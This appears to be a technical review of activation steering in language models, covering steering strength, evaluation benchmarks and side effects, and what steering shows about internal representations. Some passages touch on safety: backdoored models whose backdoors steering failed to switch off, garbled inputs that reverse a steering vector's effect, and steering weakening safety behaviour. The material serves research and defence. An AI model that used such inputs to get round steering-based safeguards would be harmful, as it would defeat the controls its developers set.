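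Whether a strength is large depends on the length of the hidden state. Adding 3 to the "red" number of (8, 1) gives (8, 4), which points the same way as (2, 1) and still decodes to "Mars". Hidden states vary considerably in length between layers and between models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the strength as a fraction of the current state's length:

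$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. The experiments test values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At 1, the added vector is as long as the hidden state itself.

Many papers, including *Steering Awareness*, instead multiply the raw difference in means by the strength. A strength of 2 then means twice the length of that particular difference, so readers cannot compare it with a strength of 2 in another paper.

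Changing the strength can also change which behaviour appears, as with Hewitt's single vector that produced four behaviours at four strengths. Combining vectors can have a similar effect. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered well for their own task but produced an unrelated behaviour when added together, so anyone who combines vectors needs to test the combination.

### Other ways to change the state

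Addition is only one way to apply a direction. Let $r = \hat v^\top h$ be the amount of $\hat v$ in the current state $h$. The table uses "red" as the direction and applies five operations to the toy model's middle state, (2, 1), and final state, (1, 3).

| Operation | Formula | (2, 1) becomes | (1, 3) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, with $\alpha = 3$ | $h + \alpha\hat v$ | (2, 4) | (1, 6) |
| Project out | $h - r\hat v$ | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
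| Clamp to $\tau = 4$ | $h + (\tau - r)\hat v$ | (2, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Rotate by 37° | see below | (1, 2) | (−1, 3) |
| Swap "Mars" and "red" | $h + V(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c)$ | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |

Adding, projecting out and clamping change only the part of the state along $\hat v$. Adding preserves the differences between states, so the second state still has 2 more of "red" than the first. Projecting out and clamping erase that difference, because they give every state the same amount of "red".

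Rotation needs a second direction, $\hat u$, at right angles to $\hat v$. If $q$ is the amount of $\hat u$ in the state, the new amounts are

$$q' = q\cos\theta - r\sin\theta, \qquad r' = q\sin\theta + r\cos\theta.$$

This preserves the state's length and everything outside the plane of the two directions. But it changes the amount of $\hat u$, and rotating by a fixed angle can overshoot. In the table, the rotation turns the second state past "red" and makes its amount of "Mars" negative.

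The coordinate swap from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* leaves unchanged whatever is at right angles to both concept vectors. It suits experiments that replace one concept with another, but it is a poor way to promote a concept, because swapping "Mars" and "red" reduces "red" in a state that already has more "red" than "Mars".

All the operations except projecting out give the same readout for the first state, because (2, 4) and (1, 2) point in the same direction. Later layers can still respond differently to the two, because an update of a given size changes the direction of a long state less than that of a short one.

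### Steering that depends on the input

Clamping is addition with a strength of $\tau - r$, so it adds less when the state already contains more of the concept. Addition with a fixed strength changes the state by the same amount whether the prompt needs a lot of steering or none.

The simplest remedy is to steer only when some condition is met. For example, a developer may want a model to refuse dangerous requests but not harmless ones. Hsu and colleagues describe CAST, which at each layer either adds the vector at a fixed strength or doesn't add it. DSAS instead uses a probe's output to set the strength, so the strength can vary gradually.

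*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) combines two adjustments to steering strength. The first reduces the strength when the hidden state already matches the desired behaviour. The second reduces it when the prompt is unlike the examples used to compute the vector, and turns steering off if the prompt is less familiar than all of those examples. The second adjustment is useful because an unfamiliar prompt can lie along the undesired direction by chance and trigger a strong, unwarranted push.

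The direction can also depend on the input. *IDEEA* (2026) groups the example states into clusters, each with its own steering direction. One version uses the direction of the cluster nearest to the current state at the last token.

Hsu and colleagues keep the direction fixed and learn how to set the strength. Their method, CLAS, computes

$$h \leftarrow h + (s^\top h + s_0)\,\hat v,$$

where the sensing vector $s$ and the number $s_0$ are different for each layer. If $s$ is zero, the strength is the constant $s_0$. Training adjusts only $s$ and $s_0$, using ten prompts per task with the desired responses. Hsu and colleagues compared CLAS with a fixed strength on 11 tasks, with 50 new test prompts for each. The table shows average scores across four models on five of these tasks.

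| Task | Fixed strength | CLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5 | 93.8 |
| Step-by-step mathematics | 42.0 | 76.0 |
| Translation into Chinese or French | 43.3 | 65.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Overly complex vocabulary | 81.8 | 77.0 |

A fixed strength was enough for sentiment and style, which need much the same change throughout the text. The tasks that gained most from CLAS need different changes at different points. CLAS could even make one field of a structured output more positive and another more negative. It was also faster to tune, taking an average of 195 seconds per task on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3,910 seconds for a search over fixed strengths.

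These gains may not come from adapting to the input. CLAS learned separate settings for each layer, whereas the fixed method used one strength for all layers, and DSAS, which also adapts to the input, did no better than a fixed strength. CLAS also trains thousands of parameters per layer, so it can score well even with a meaningless direction. On Qwen2.5-7B, CLAS averaged 86.5 with the proper directions and 72.4 with random ones, while a fixed strength averaged 65.1 with the proper directions. Success with CLAS is therefore weak evidence that the chosen direction represents the concept.

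### How GPT-6 Astra edited a smaller model

On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra had improved Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics by changing 0.016 per cent of its weights. The score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. They presented this as a new way of programming neural networks. Wang and colleagues, at UC San Diego, argue in four steps that it was really context-dependent steering. Barry (2026) gives most of the details in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*

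1. **Find a direction.** Astra's direction, $u$, is an ordinary difference in means, repetitive minus productive, from four pairs of short texts. Astra scaled it to length 1.

2. **Find what pushes the model along it.** Neuron $n$ adds its output vector $w_n$, multiplied by its activation $a_n(h)$, to the residual stream, so it adds $a_n(h)\,(u^\top w_n)$ along $u$.

3. **Change the weights.** In layers 15 and 19, Astra chose the 64 neurons that added most along $u$ on repetitive text, and replaced each output vector with
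$$w_n' = w_n - k\,(u^\top w_n)\,u.$$
With $k = 1$, this would project $u$ out of the vector. Astra used $k = 6$, which multiplies the part along $u$ by −5.

4. **Add up the effect.** If $S$ is the set of edited neurons in a layer, the new output is
$$\mathrm{MLP}'(h) = \mathrm{MLP}(h) + \alpha(h)\,u, \qquad \alpha(h) = -k\sum_{n \in S} a_n(h)\,(u^\top w_n).$$

The last line is activation steering with a fixed direction, $u$, and a strength that depends on the current activations. Suppose an edited neuron has $u^\top w_n = 0.5$. When its activation is 0.2, it adds 0.1 along $u$ before the edit and −0.5 after it, a change of −0.6. When its activation is zero, the edit has no effect.

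In Qwen, the edit is stronger when the model is looping. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports that, before the edit, the chosen neurons added 56 per cent more along $u$ on looping text than on finished answers in layer 15, and 42 per cent more in layer 19.

Astra found $u$ in 15 minutes, then spent about eight hours choosing the neurons and the value of $k$. Barry gives the accuracy of the versions it tried on training problems:

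| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All neurons, $k = 1$ | 33% |
| All neurons, $k = 2$ | 43% |
| All neurons, $k = 3$ | 48% |
| 64 neurons per layer, $k = 6$ | 55% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |

Astra tested each version on a new batch of problems, so small differences may be due to chance. The comparison with a random direction is the most useful because it shows that the gain depends on $u$.

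In Astra's edit, the formula $-k\,(u^\top w_n)$ sets how much each neuron's activation counts towards the steering strength. Wang and colleagues kept the direction $u$ but replaced these fixed weights with a trained sensing vector, and improved the edit further. Barry also kept $u$ but chose the weights by linear programming, a standard optimisation method, requiring a strong push on looping tokens and almost none on productive ones. His edit changed an eighth as many of the model's weights as Astra's and scored about the same on MATH-500, at 51.7 per cent against 50.9.

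Most of the improvement in mathematics came from reducing looping. The edit cut the share of answers that reached the 32,768-token limit from 93 to 33 per cent. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), an independent test found that the original model, with its long reasoning mode off as it is by default, already scored 44 to 52 per cent at the same limit. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent.

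### A constant vector is a bias term

If the strength is constant and the software steers every position, the same change can be written into the model permanently. Many neural-network layers compute $Wx + b$, where the bias $b$ is a vector that does not depend on the input. Adding a steering vector to the output gives

$$(Wx + b) + \alpha v = Wx + (b + \alpha v),$$

so steering is exactly the same as replacing $b$ with $b + \alpha v$. Turner and colleagues accordingly describe steering vectors as "virtual bias terms". The equivalence fails if the software steers only some positions or varies the strength, because a bias is the same everywhere.

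The linear layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B have no bias terms, but Syed found that training can create something very similar to one. He trained a small number of the model's weights on its own correct answers, and the largest changes affected a few internal numbers that hardly vary. One of them averages −2.688 with a standard deviation of 0.067. If such a number has mean $\mu$ and training changes its output vector by $\Delta$, the change adds almost exactly $\mu\Delta$ at every position.

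To test this, Syed trained only the output vectors of four such numbers, in the first three layers. He then calculated the constant vector that this edit should add to each layer and added the three vectors to the original model. With the vectors, the model scored 45.8 per cent on 96 MATH-500 problems, compared with 42.7 for the trained edit and 11.5 for the original model. The vectors did not fully reproduce the edit, since the model finished 57 answers with them and 69 with the edit. The choice of layer also mattered, as adding the sum of all three vectors to the first layer alone gave an accuracy of only about 21 per cent on the full test.

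Syed also combined Astra's edit with a larger trained edit at different strengths:

| Strength of the trained edit | MATH-500 score | Answers that hit the token limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Astra's edit alone) | 52.1% | 32.0% |
| 0.25 | 59.8% | 20.9% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 0.5% |

At full strength, nearly every answer finished, but many finished too early, and the median length was 1,068 tokens. This setting had the lowest score, yet someone tuning the strength only to stop the looping would have chosen it.

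### A procedure for choosing the settings

A search over settings can produce a good score by luck. Suppose a vector has no effect, the model gets 50 per cent of questions right, and a researcher tries 32 layers and 10 strengths on the same 50 questions. If the 320 scores varied independently, the best would be about 70 per cent. Neighbouring settings give similar answers, so the real overestimate would be smaller, but the researcher can measure it only by testing the chosen setting on new questions.

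Panickssery and colleagues chose their layer using the same 50 questions per behaviour on which they reported results. This probably had little effect on the results, because they used layer 13 for all seven behaviours, even in the 13B model, where layer 14 or 15 was usually better. Barry chose his settings on a separate set of 128 problems and reported results only on other data. The following procedure also uses separate data to choose settings, and takes its two-stage search from *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026).

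1. Before computing the vector, divide the prompts into three sets: one for computing it, one for choosing the settings and one for the final test.
2. Decide which positions to steer. If there is doubt, treat the prompt, its last token and the generated tokens as separate options, and tune the strength for each.
3. Scan the layers with a few positive and negative strengths, expressed as fractions of the usual length of the hidden states. Keep the layer with the largest difference between the strongest effects in the two directions.
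4. Test more strengths at that layer. Discard any setting that damages the model's other abilities too much. The Jungian study discarded settings at which the model completed fewer than 80 per cent of its tasks.
5. Among the remaining settings, choose the weakest one that has the desired effect.
6. Fix all the settings and run the final test once. Include the unsteered model and a random vector of the same length, applied in the same way.

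## Measuring whether steering worked and what it damaged

A strong enough steering vector can make a model mention weddings in every sentence and leave it unable to answer a question. If we only counted mentions of weddings, we would judge this a success. The final test also has to measure how the vector affected the rest of the model's behaviour, and whether a simpler method would have worked as well.

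### What a fair test includes

Scoring multiple-choice questions takes little compute because it requires only the probabilities of two letters. But a vector that changes which letter the model chooses may not change what it writes. Panickssery and colleagues' refusal vector made Llama 2 7B Chat more likely to choose the refusing option, but the ratings of its open-ended answers stayed the same.

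Questionnaires have a similar weakness, because a vector that makes a model describe itself as cautious may have little effect on its decisions. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, computed vectors by nine methods and tested them on four open models. They applied the same vector at the same strength while a model answered questions about its attitude to risk and while it performed a task that involved taking risks. The models' answers and their behavior depended on largely separate directions.

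Free-form answers need a human or machine judge, which should score fluency and relevance separately from the desired behaviour. Otherwise an answer that ignores the question can still score well. Tasks unrelated to the steering vector, such as a test of general knowledge, show whether the model has lost other abilities.

The test also needs a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, added at the same layer and positions. In a model of width $d$, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for a width of 4,096, so the random vector is nearly at right angles to the steering vector. If it changes the score just as much, the chosen direction doesn't explain the effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) found that perturbations at right angles to a steering vector were nearly as effective as the vector itself, across several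 models and traits.

Finally, researchers should compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning, and put similar effort into optimizing each method. A researcher who tries 20 strengths for the steering vector but only one wording for the prompt gives steering an advantage.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale in AxBench (2025). They used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and 500 concepts taken from the automatic labels of sparse autoencoder features. Each method had to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. For example, if the concept is "baseball" and the instruction is "Write a poem", a good answer is a poem that mentions baseball naturally. For the prompting method, another model wrote a prompt instructing Gemma to include the concept.

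A judge from OpenAI's GPT-4o family gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. An invented example shows why this suits steering better than an ordinary average:

| Strength | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
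|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Strong | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A vector that does nothing can get the same ordinary average as one that partly works. The harmonic mean is above zero only if an answer does all three things to some extent.

The results were poor for steering. These are the approximate average scores over both models, out of a possible 2:

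| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.62 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.17 |

LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Difference in means scored about a quarter as much as prompting, although it was among the best methods in AxBench's other test, detecting whether a text contained a concept. This is another case where a direction that works well for reading a hidden state does not work well for changing it.

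Prompting may have an unfair advantage because Gemma's developers trained the model to follow instructions. That matters when judging how well the model's internal directions represent concepts, but not when someone only wants the model to mention baseball.

### How far the gap has closed

ReFT-r1 and difference in means both steer with a single direction, so the gap between their scores of 0.54 and 0.24 must come largely from how each method finds that direction. This is consistent with Hewitt's report that trained vectors have an advantage, for which he cites his companion note *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators* among other studies. He adds that trained vectors cause less crosstalk between behaviours.

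RePS, which trains a vector both to promote and to suppress a concept, narrowed the gap between steering and prompting on AxBench but did not close it. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that its vectors suppressed concepts as well as vectors trained with a simpler objective in Gemma 2, and better in the larger Gemma 3 models.

Sparse autoencoders have partly recovered too. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that AxBench had used badly labelled features. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people gave their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. A feature matched a tag if it was active through much of the text in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. They dropped rarely used tags, as well as features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum. For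 each feature, they chose a steering strength from 20 values, using cross-validation to avoid scoring the feature on the same answers used to choose its strength.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "an exercise in *controlled* damage". On Gemma-2-9B, the features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still scored below prompting. The gap had mostly disappeared on the rating for including the concept, so what remained must lie mainly in fluency and in following the instruction.

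The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, and LoRA might also have scored higher on the new labels. Prompting did, perhaps because the new labels are simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose concepts for which they had found a good feature, whereas a user normally starts with a concept and hopes the dictionary has a feature for it. In a better-controlled comparison, their chosen features beat randomly chosen ones even when both kept their old automatic labels. This was true even without the filter for effects on the output, so some of the original failure was due to which features AxBench tested.

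Their study also raises doubts about the judge, which gave a concept score of 0 to several answers that plainly fitted the label or came very close. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates rated some answers higher than the judge did, though there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another. Errors that affect all methods equally don't change how the methods rank, but they make the absolute scores hard to interpret.

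### Inputs on which the vector works backwards

All these scores are averages, and an average can rise while the scores on many individual inputs fall. Suppose a vector raises the score for the desired answer by 2 on six questions and lowers it by 1 on four. The average effect is +0.8, but the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on 40 per cent of the questions.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that this happens often. They applied Contrastive Activation Addition to 40 multiple-choice datasets, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question they measured

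$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)$$

at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, where $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour. They then fitted a straight line to the seven values and called its slope the steerability. If $m$ is 1, 2 and 3 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, for example, the slope is 1. A negative slope means that adding the vector made the desired answer less likely.

Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets they made up almost half. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the questions often fell into two separate clusters, as they did for myopic reward. The higher average that Panickssery and colleagues reported for that behaviour may therefore combine a strong effect on some questions with little or no effect on others.

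A negative slope doesn't always change the answer. If $m$ falls from 3 to 2, the probability of the desired letter falls from 0.95 to 0.88, and the model still chooses it. But someone steering a model to make it safer would want to know about negative slopes, which don't show up in the average.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was "A", and others when it was "B". Where the options were "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" was generally easier. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words in the examples used to compute the vectors, so balancing isn't enough to prevent these biases. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

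The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This suggests that how easily a behaviour can be steered depends mostly on the behaviour itself or the questions written to capture it, and less on the model.

### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

It would save effort to know in advance which vectors will fail. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for warning signs in the examples themselves, using 36 of the same kind of dataset and Llama-2-7B-Chat. One useful sign was how well the individual differences agree with the steering vector. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two hidden states in pair $i$, the agreement is

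$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\delta_i, v).$$

If each difference is the sum of a shared part of length $a$ and a pair-specific part of length $b$, at right angles to each other, the cosine is about $a/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. It is 0.71 if the two parts are equally long and 0.32 if the pair-specific part is three times as long as the shared part. Braun found that steering was more reliable on datasets with higher agreement, and on datasets where the states with and without the behaviour were better separated along the steering vector.

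Both checks need only the hidden states already saved to compute the vector. But high agreement doesn't show that the vector represents the intended behaviour, because any other difference the pairs share would also raise agreement.

Braun also compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute a vector. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but they worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Rewriting the prompts is therefore unlikely to help when a behaviour is hard to steer. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to capture some behaviours. Another explanation, which Tan and colleagues also consider, is that some of the datasets are poor. Questions that don't all test the same behaviour would also produce differences that point in different directions and groups that overlap.

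The logit lens offers a quicker check for concepts tied to a particular word. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures whether multiplying the steering direction by the unembedding matrix gives the target token a high score, which takes one forward pass. The measure's correlation with how well steering worked was 0.63 to 0.92 across layers and 0.86 to 0.91 across concepts in five models. It is less clear how to apply the measure to a behaviour such as sycophancy, which has no single target token.

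*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) introduces SteerBoost, which uses the hidden states at the first few tokens of a steered answer to predict whether the full answer will succeed or will fail in one of two ways. Searching over steering strengths then takes less compute, because the software can abandon a bad setting without generating and judging whole answers.

None of these methods fixes a vector that shifts the model's behavior opposite to the intended direction on some inputs. Adjusting the vector's strength or direction for each input might, but a test of such a method should report the share of inputs on which behavior still shifts the wrong way, as well as the average score.

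### Inputs unlike the examples

A steering vector is useful only if it works on prompts its maker did not foresee. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The vectors usually still worked, though less well on average. Behaviours that were easy to steer without the added instructions tended to remain easy to steer with them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, which is a drawback because the usual reason for steering is to make a model do something it would not otherwise do.

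Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They computed vectors from multiple-choice questions for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 Instruct. On new questions from the same datasets, steering worked up to a strength of about 2 in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one, and the effect declined at higher strengths. They then wrote a more realistic set of 540 questions about nine traits, half requiring a choice and half an open-ended answer. One was whether leaders in a crisis should centralise decisions or rely on their team. The vectors made no obvious difference to the answers on this set.

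Tan and colleagues kept the multiple-choice questions and changed the instructions around them, whereas Hao and colleagues changed the questions and also replaced answer letters with free text. Steering may have failed in Hao and colleagues' test partly because they computed the vectors at answer letters. They also used the unsteered 70B model as the judge without checking its ratings against people's. Whatever its cause, the failure matters because most users would care about realistic questions with free-form answers.

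Hao and colleagues saw diminishing returns beyond about 80 examples, and vectors computed from 160 had almost the same effect as those computed from several times as many. This is roughly what we would expect from averaging, since 80 pairs already remove most of the noise.

Hao and colleagues also ran an automated search and found inputs that reverse a vector's effect, but these were partly garbled phrases that a user is unlikely to type by accident.

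### Damage to the rest of the model

Hao and colleagues checked for side effects by steering both models at a strength of 2 and testing them on MMLU. The table shows the average change from the unsteered score, in per cent, for vectors computed from different numbers of examples.

| Examples | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7 | −60.0 |
| 2 | −8.9 | −31.6 |
| 3 | −4.8 | −17.3 |
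| 5 | +3.2 | −9.0 |
| 21 | +2.1 | −13.8 |
| 55 | +3.2 | −7.4 |
| 89 | +3.7 | −8.4 |

A steering vector made from a single example is clearly harmful. With vectors made from five or more examples, the small model's score on this part of MMLU did not drop. Its slight gains may be due to chance, because this part has only 285 questions.

The larger model did worse in every row. Hao and colleagues still conclude that larger models resist damage better, because the 70B model's answers stayed coherent at strengths that made the 8B model's answers incoherent. Since the two measures give opposite results, the study doesn't settle whether larger models are more resistant. The researchers also scaled the raw difference in means, so a strength of 2 may not be equivalent in the two models.

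Perplexity is another common measure of damage. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\Big),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. In Llama 3 8B, steering at a strength of only 1 raised perplexity on almost all combinations of vector and topic.

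Not all of this rise in perplexity is damage, because Hao and colleagues measured it on answers that the unsteered model had written. On average, no other model can predict a model's own samples better than that model can, so any change in behaviour, including the intended one, tends to raise perplexity on them. Using text by other writers avoids this problem. In a preliminary test on a large collection of existing text, Hao and colleagues steered a small Gemma model with a sparse autoencoder feature for French. Of the texts they sampled, the model's predictions improved most on one in French and worsened most on one in Dutch. Comparing individual texts in this way shows where steering made predictions worse, which a single average would hide.

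Steering can also weaken a model's safety behaviour as a side effect.

### When steering is worth using

Prompting is usually a better choice than steering when the desired behavior is easy to put into words, such as mentioning baseball. Prompting scored higher on AxBench, it doesn't require access to the model's hidden states, and anyone can read the instructions. Even where the two methods score about the same, steering needs some other advantage to be worth using.

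Steering can also resist users who try to persuade the model to ignore its instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that vectors trained with RePS kept suppressing a concept under attacks that defeated prompting. The vector isn't part of the text, so a user can't simply tell the model to ignore it. Hao and colleagues showed with garbled inputs that this protection has limits, at least against someone who can run an automated search on the steered model.

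A vector also takes up no room in the prompt, and a developer can change its strength gradually or switch it off. That makes it practical to serve several behaviours from one model without storing a separately fine-tuned version for each. Using a vector in place of a one-line instruction shortens the prompt only slightly, but the reduction is larger when it replaces a long list of examples that the model would have to process with every request.

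Some faults are also hard to correct by instruction. A model that is already repeating itself, like the small Qwen model that Wang and colleagues studied, may not be able to follow an instruction to stop. But switching off that model's long reasoning mode helped about as much as steering, so simple settings are worth trying before computing a vector.

The case for steering is stronger in research, where the aim is often to learn what a direction does. Jørgensen and Hansen think the damage makes feature steering less useful in products, but they value it as a check on labels. If adding a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably not an artifact of the texts used to choose it. Kocielnik and colleagues used steering because they needed exactly the same intervention during a questionnaire and a task. A prompt could not guarantee this, since the same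 sentence might affect the model differently in the two settings.

A developer can use a prompt and a steering vector together. The relevant comparison is therefore between the best prompt alone and the same prompt with the vector, tested on the kind of input that users will send.

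## What steering can and cannot show about internal representations

Researchers often steer a model to find out what a direction represents. If adding a vector labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, this shows that the later layers respond to the vector by producing text about baseball. It doesn't show that the unsteered model's hidden states contain this vector when it reads about baseball, or that the unsteered model relies on the vector when it writes about baseball.

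A toy network that adds two numbers illustrates the difference. It has three internal units. "Answer" holds the sum, "copy" holds the same sum but affects nothing, and "spare" is always zero. The output is answer plus spare. For 2 + 3, the state (answer, copy, spare) is (5, 5, 0) and the output is 5. For 4 + 5, the state is (9, 9, 0) and the output is 9.

Adding 4 to either "spare" or "answer" in the first state changes the output from 5 to 9, so steering can't distinguish the unit that carries the sum from one that the network doesn't normally use. Swapping a unit's values between the two runs can distinguish them. Swapping the values of "answer" swaps the outputs, but swapping the values of "spare" changes nothing, because both are zero.

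A swap can also mislead. Suppose we swap along the direction $v = (0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes "copy" and "spare". The first state's component along $v$ is $5/\sqrt{2}$, and the second's is $9/\sqrt{2}$. Replacing the first component with the second adds (0, 2, 2) to the first state, which makes the state (5, 7, 2) and the output 7. The output moves halfway from 5 to 9, although the network normally uses neither "copy" nor "spare" to produce its answer. Swapping along "copy" and "spare" separately exposes the error, because neither swap has any effect.

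A direction that is good for detection may also have no more effect than a random one when added to a model's activations. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They steered along a probe direction built from six questions that Anthropic had published for catching such models, but this worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, so steering can sometimes affect these backdoors, but a user would not normally know the trigger.

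### Splitting a concept vector

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that splits concept vectors to find out which part affects what the model says. To get a vector for a concept, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and saved the hidden state just before the reply. They then subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts.

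A sum of 16 J-lens vectors with positive weights, used to approximate each concept vector, accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance.

The test was the task in which the model thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. The researchers swapped the model's chosen item for another one, using either the J-lens part, the remainder or the items' own J-lens vectors. They rescaled all the changes to the same size and counted how often the new item entered the model's top five outputs:

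| Vectors used for the swap | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| The items' own J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-lens part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

A small part of a concept vector can account for most of its effect on what the model says. Most of any steering vector computed as a difference in means may therefore be unrelated to the behaviour it produces, and the similarity between two vectors is a poor guide to whether they will have the same effect.

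The rescaling is one of two features of the test that favour the J-lens part. This part has 6.5 per cent of the variance and therefore about a quarter of the vector's length, so the remainder is nearly four times as long. Rescaling the two to equal length shows which is more effective per unit of length, but not which contributes more in the original proportions. Gurnee and colleagues partly addressed this in another test, where they asked the model to report an injected thought. The remainder produced few correct reports even at strengths several times larger.

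The other is the choice of output. J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that make the model say particular words, and the test measured whether the model said those words. Two-step questions give a stricter test of the same kind of split, because the swapped concept and the answer are different words, and the J-lens part did better there too.

### What the clamp rules out

The remainder still had a small effect. It might affect the output directly or cause later layers to recompute the concept and write it along the J-lens vectors. To find out which, Gurnee and colleagues first ran the model without any intervention and recorded the amounts of the relevant J-lens vectors at every position and layer. They then ran it with the remainder swapped or injected, and kept resetting those amounts to the recorded values.

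If the columns of $V$ are the J-lens vectors, $c_0$ holds the recorded amounts and $c = V^{+}h$ holds the current ones, the reset can be written as

$$h \leftarrow h + V(c_0 - c).$$

This is clamping, applied to several vectors at once. It does not change anything at right angles to the J-lens vectors, so the remainder can still affect later layers in other ways. With the clamp, the remainder's effect fell to zero in the swap test and nearly to zero in the injection test. The researchers conclude that the small effect the remainder had without the clamp passed through the J-lens directions.

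The swap test supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to. In the last few layers, a word's J-lens vector is almost the same as its row in the unembedding matrix. If the clamp also acts in those layers, it holds the word's own score nearly constant, apart from normalisation, so the word could not rise in the output by any route. The two-step questions are again more informative, because the clamp held the intermediate concept in place while the researchers measured a different word. The clamp still removed most of the remainder's effect on those questions.

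### Asking a model whether it notices

A model that responds to a vector by talking about a concept may not be able to tell that the concept is present in its hidden states. In late 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested for this ability by adding a concept vector while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls this method concept injection. The prompt doesn't mention the concept, so the model can't identify it from the prompt.

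A model steered towards "bread" tends to write about bread, and might then infer from its own words that bread was the injected thought. Lindsey's strict criterion therefore requires the model to report an injected thought before it has named the concept.

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, identified the injected concept in at most 20 per cent of trials, according to the news report *LLMs show a “highly unreliable” capacity to describe their own internal processes*. When asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 succeeded in 42 per cent. The effect disappeared if the concept was injected at too early or too late a layer. Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026) adds that there were no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent.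 Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment with single J-lens vectors. Without an injection, Sonnet 4.5 was most likely to answer "elephant" once the reply said a thought had been detected. The J-lens already showed "elephant" at the comma after "If so" in the user's message. The researchers therefore injected vectors for other words into the user's message, and the model reported the injected word in most trials. Injecting "lightning" made it say "lightning" where it named the thought, but not earlier in the reply.

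This timing suggests that the vector does more than make a word likely everywhere. Reporting also depends partly on attention heads that relay J-lens vectors between positions. When the researchers disabled the 1 per cent of middle-layer heads that do this best, the reporting rate fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. However, they measured the output at the opening quotation mark, where the model has to name a thought. This version therefore tests whether the model can name the concept, and provides little evidence about whether it notices the injection.

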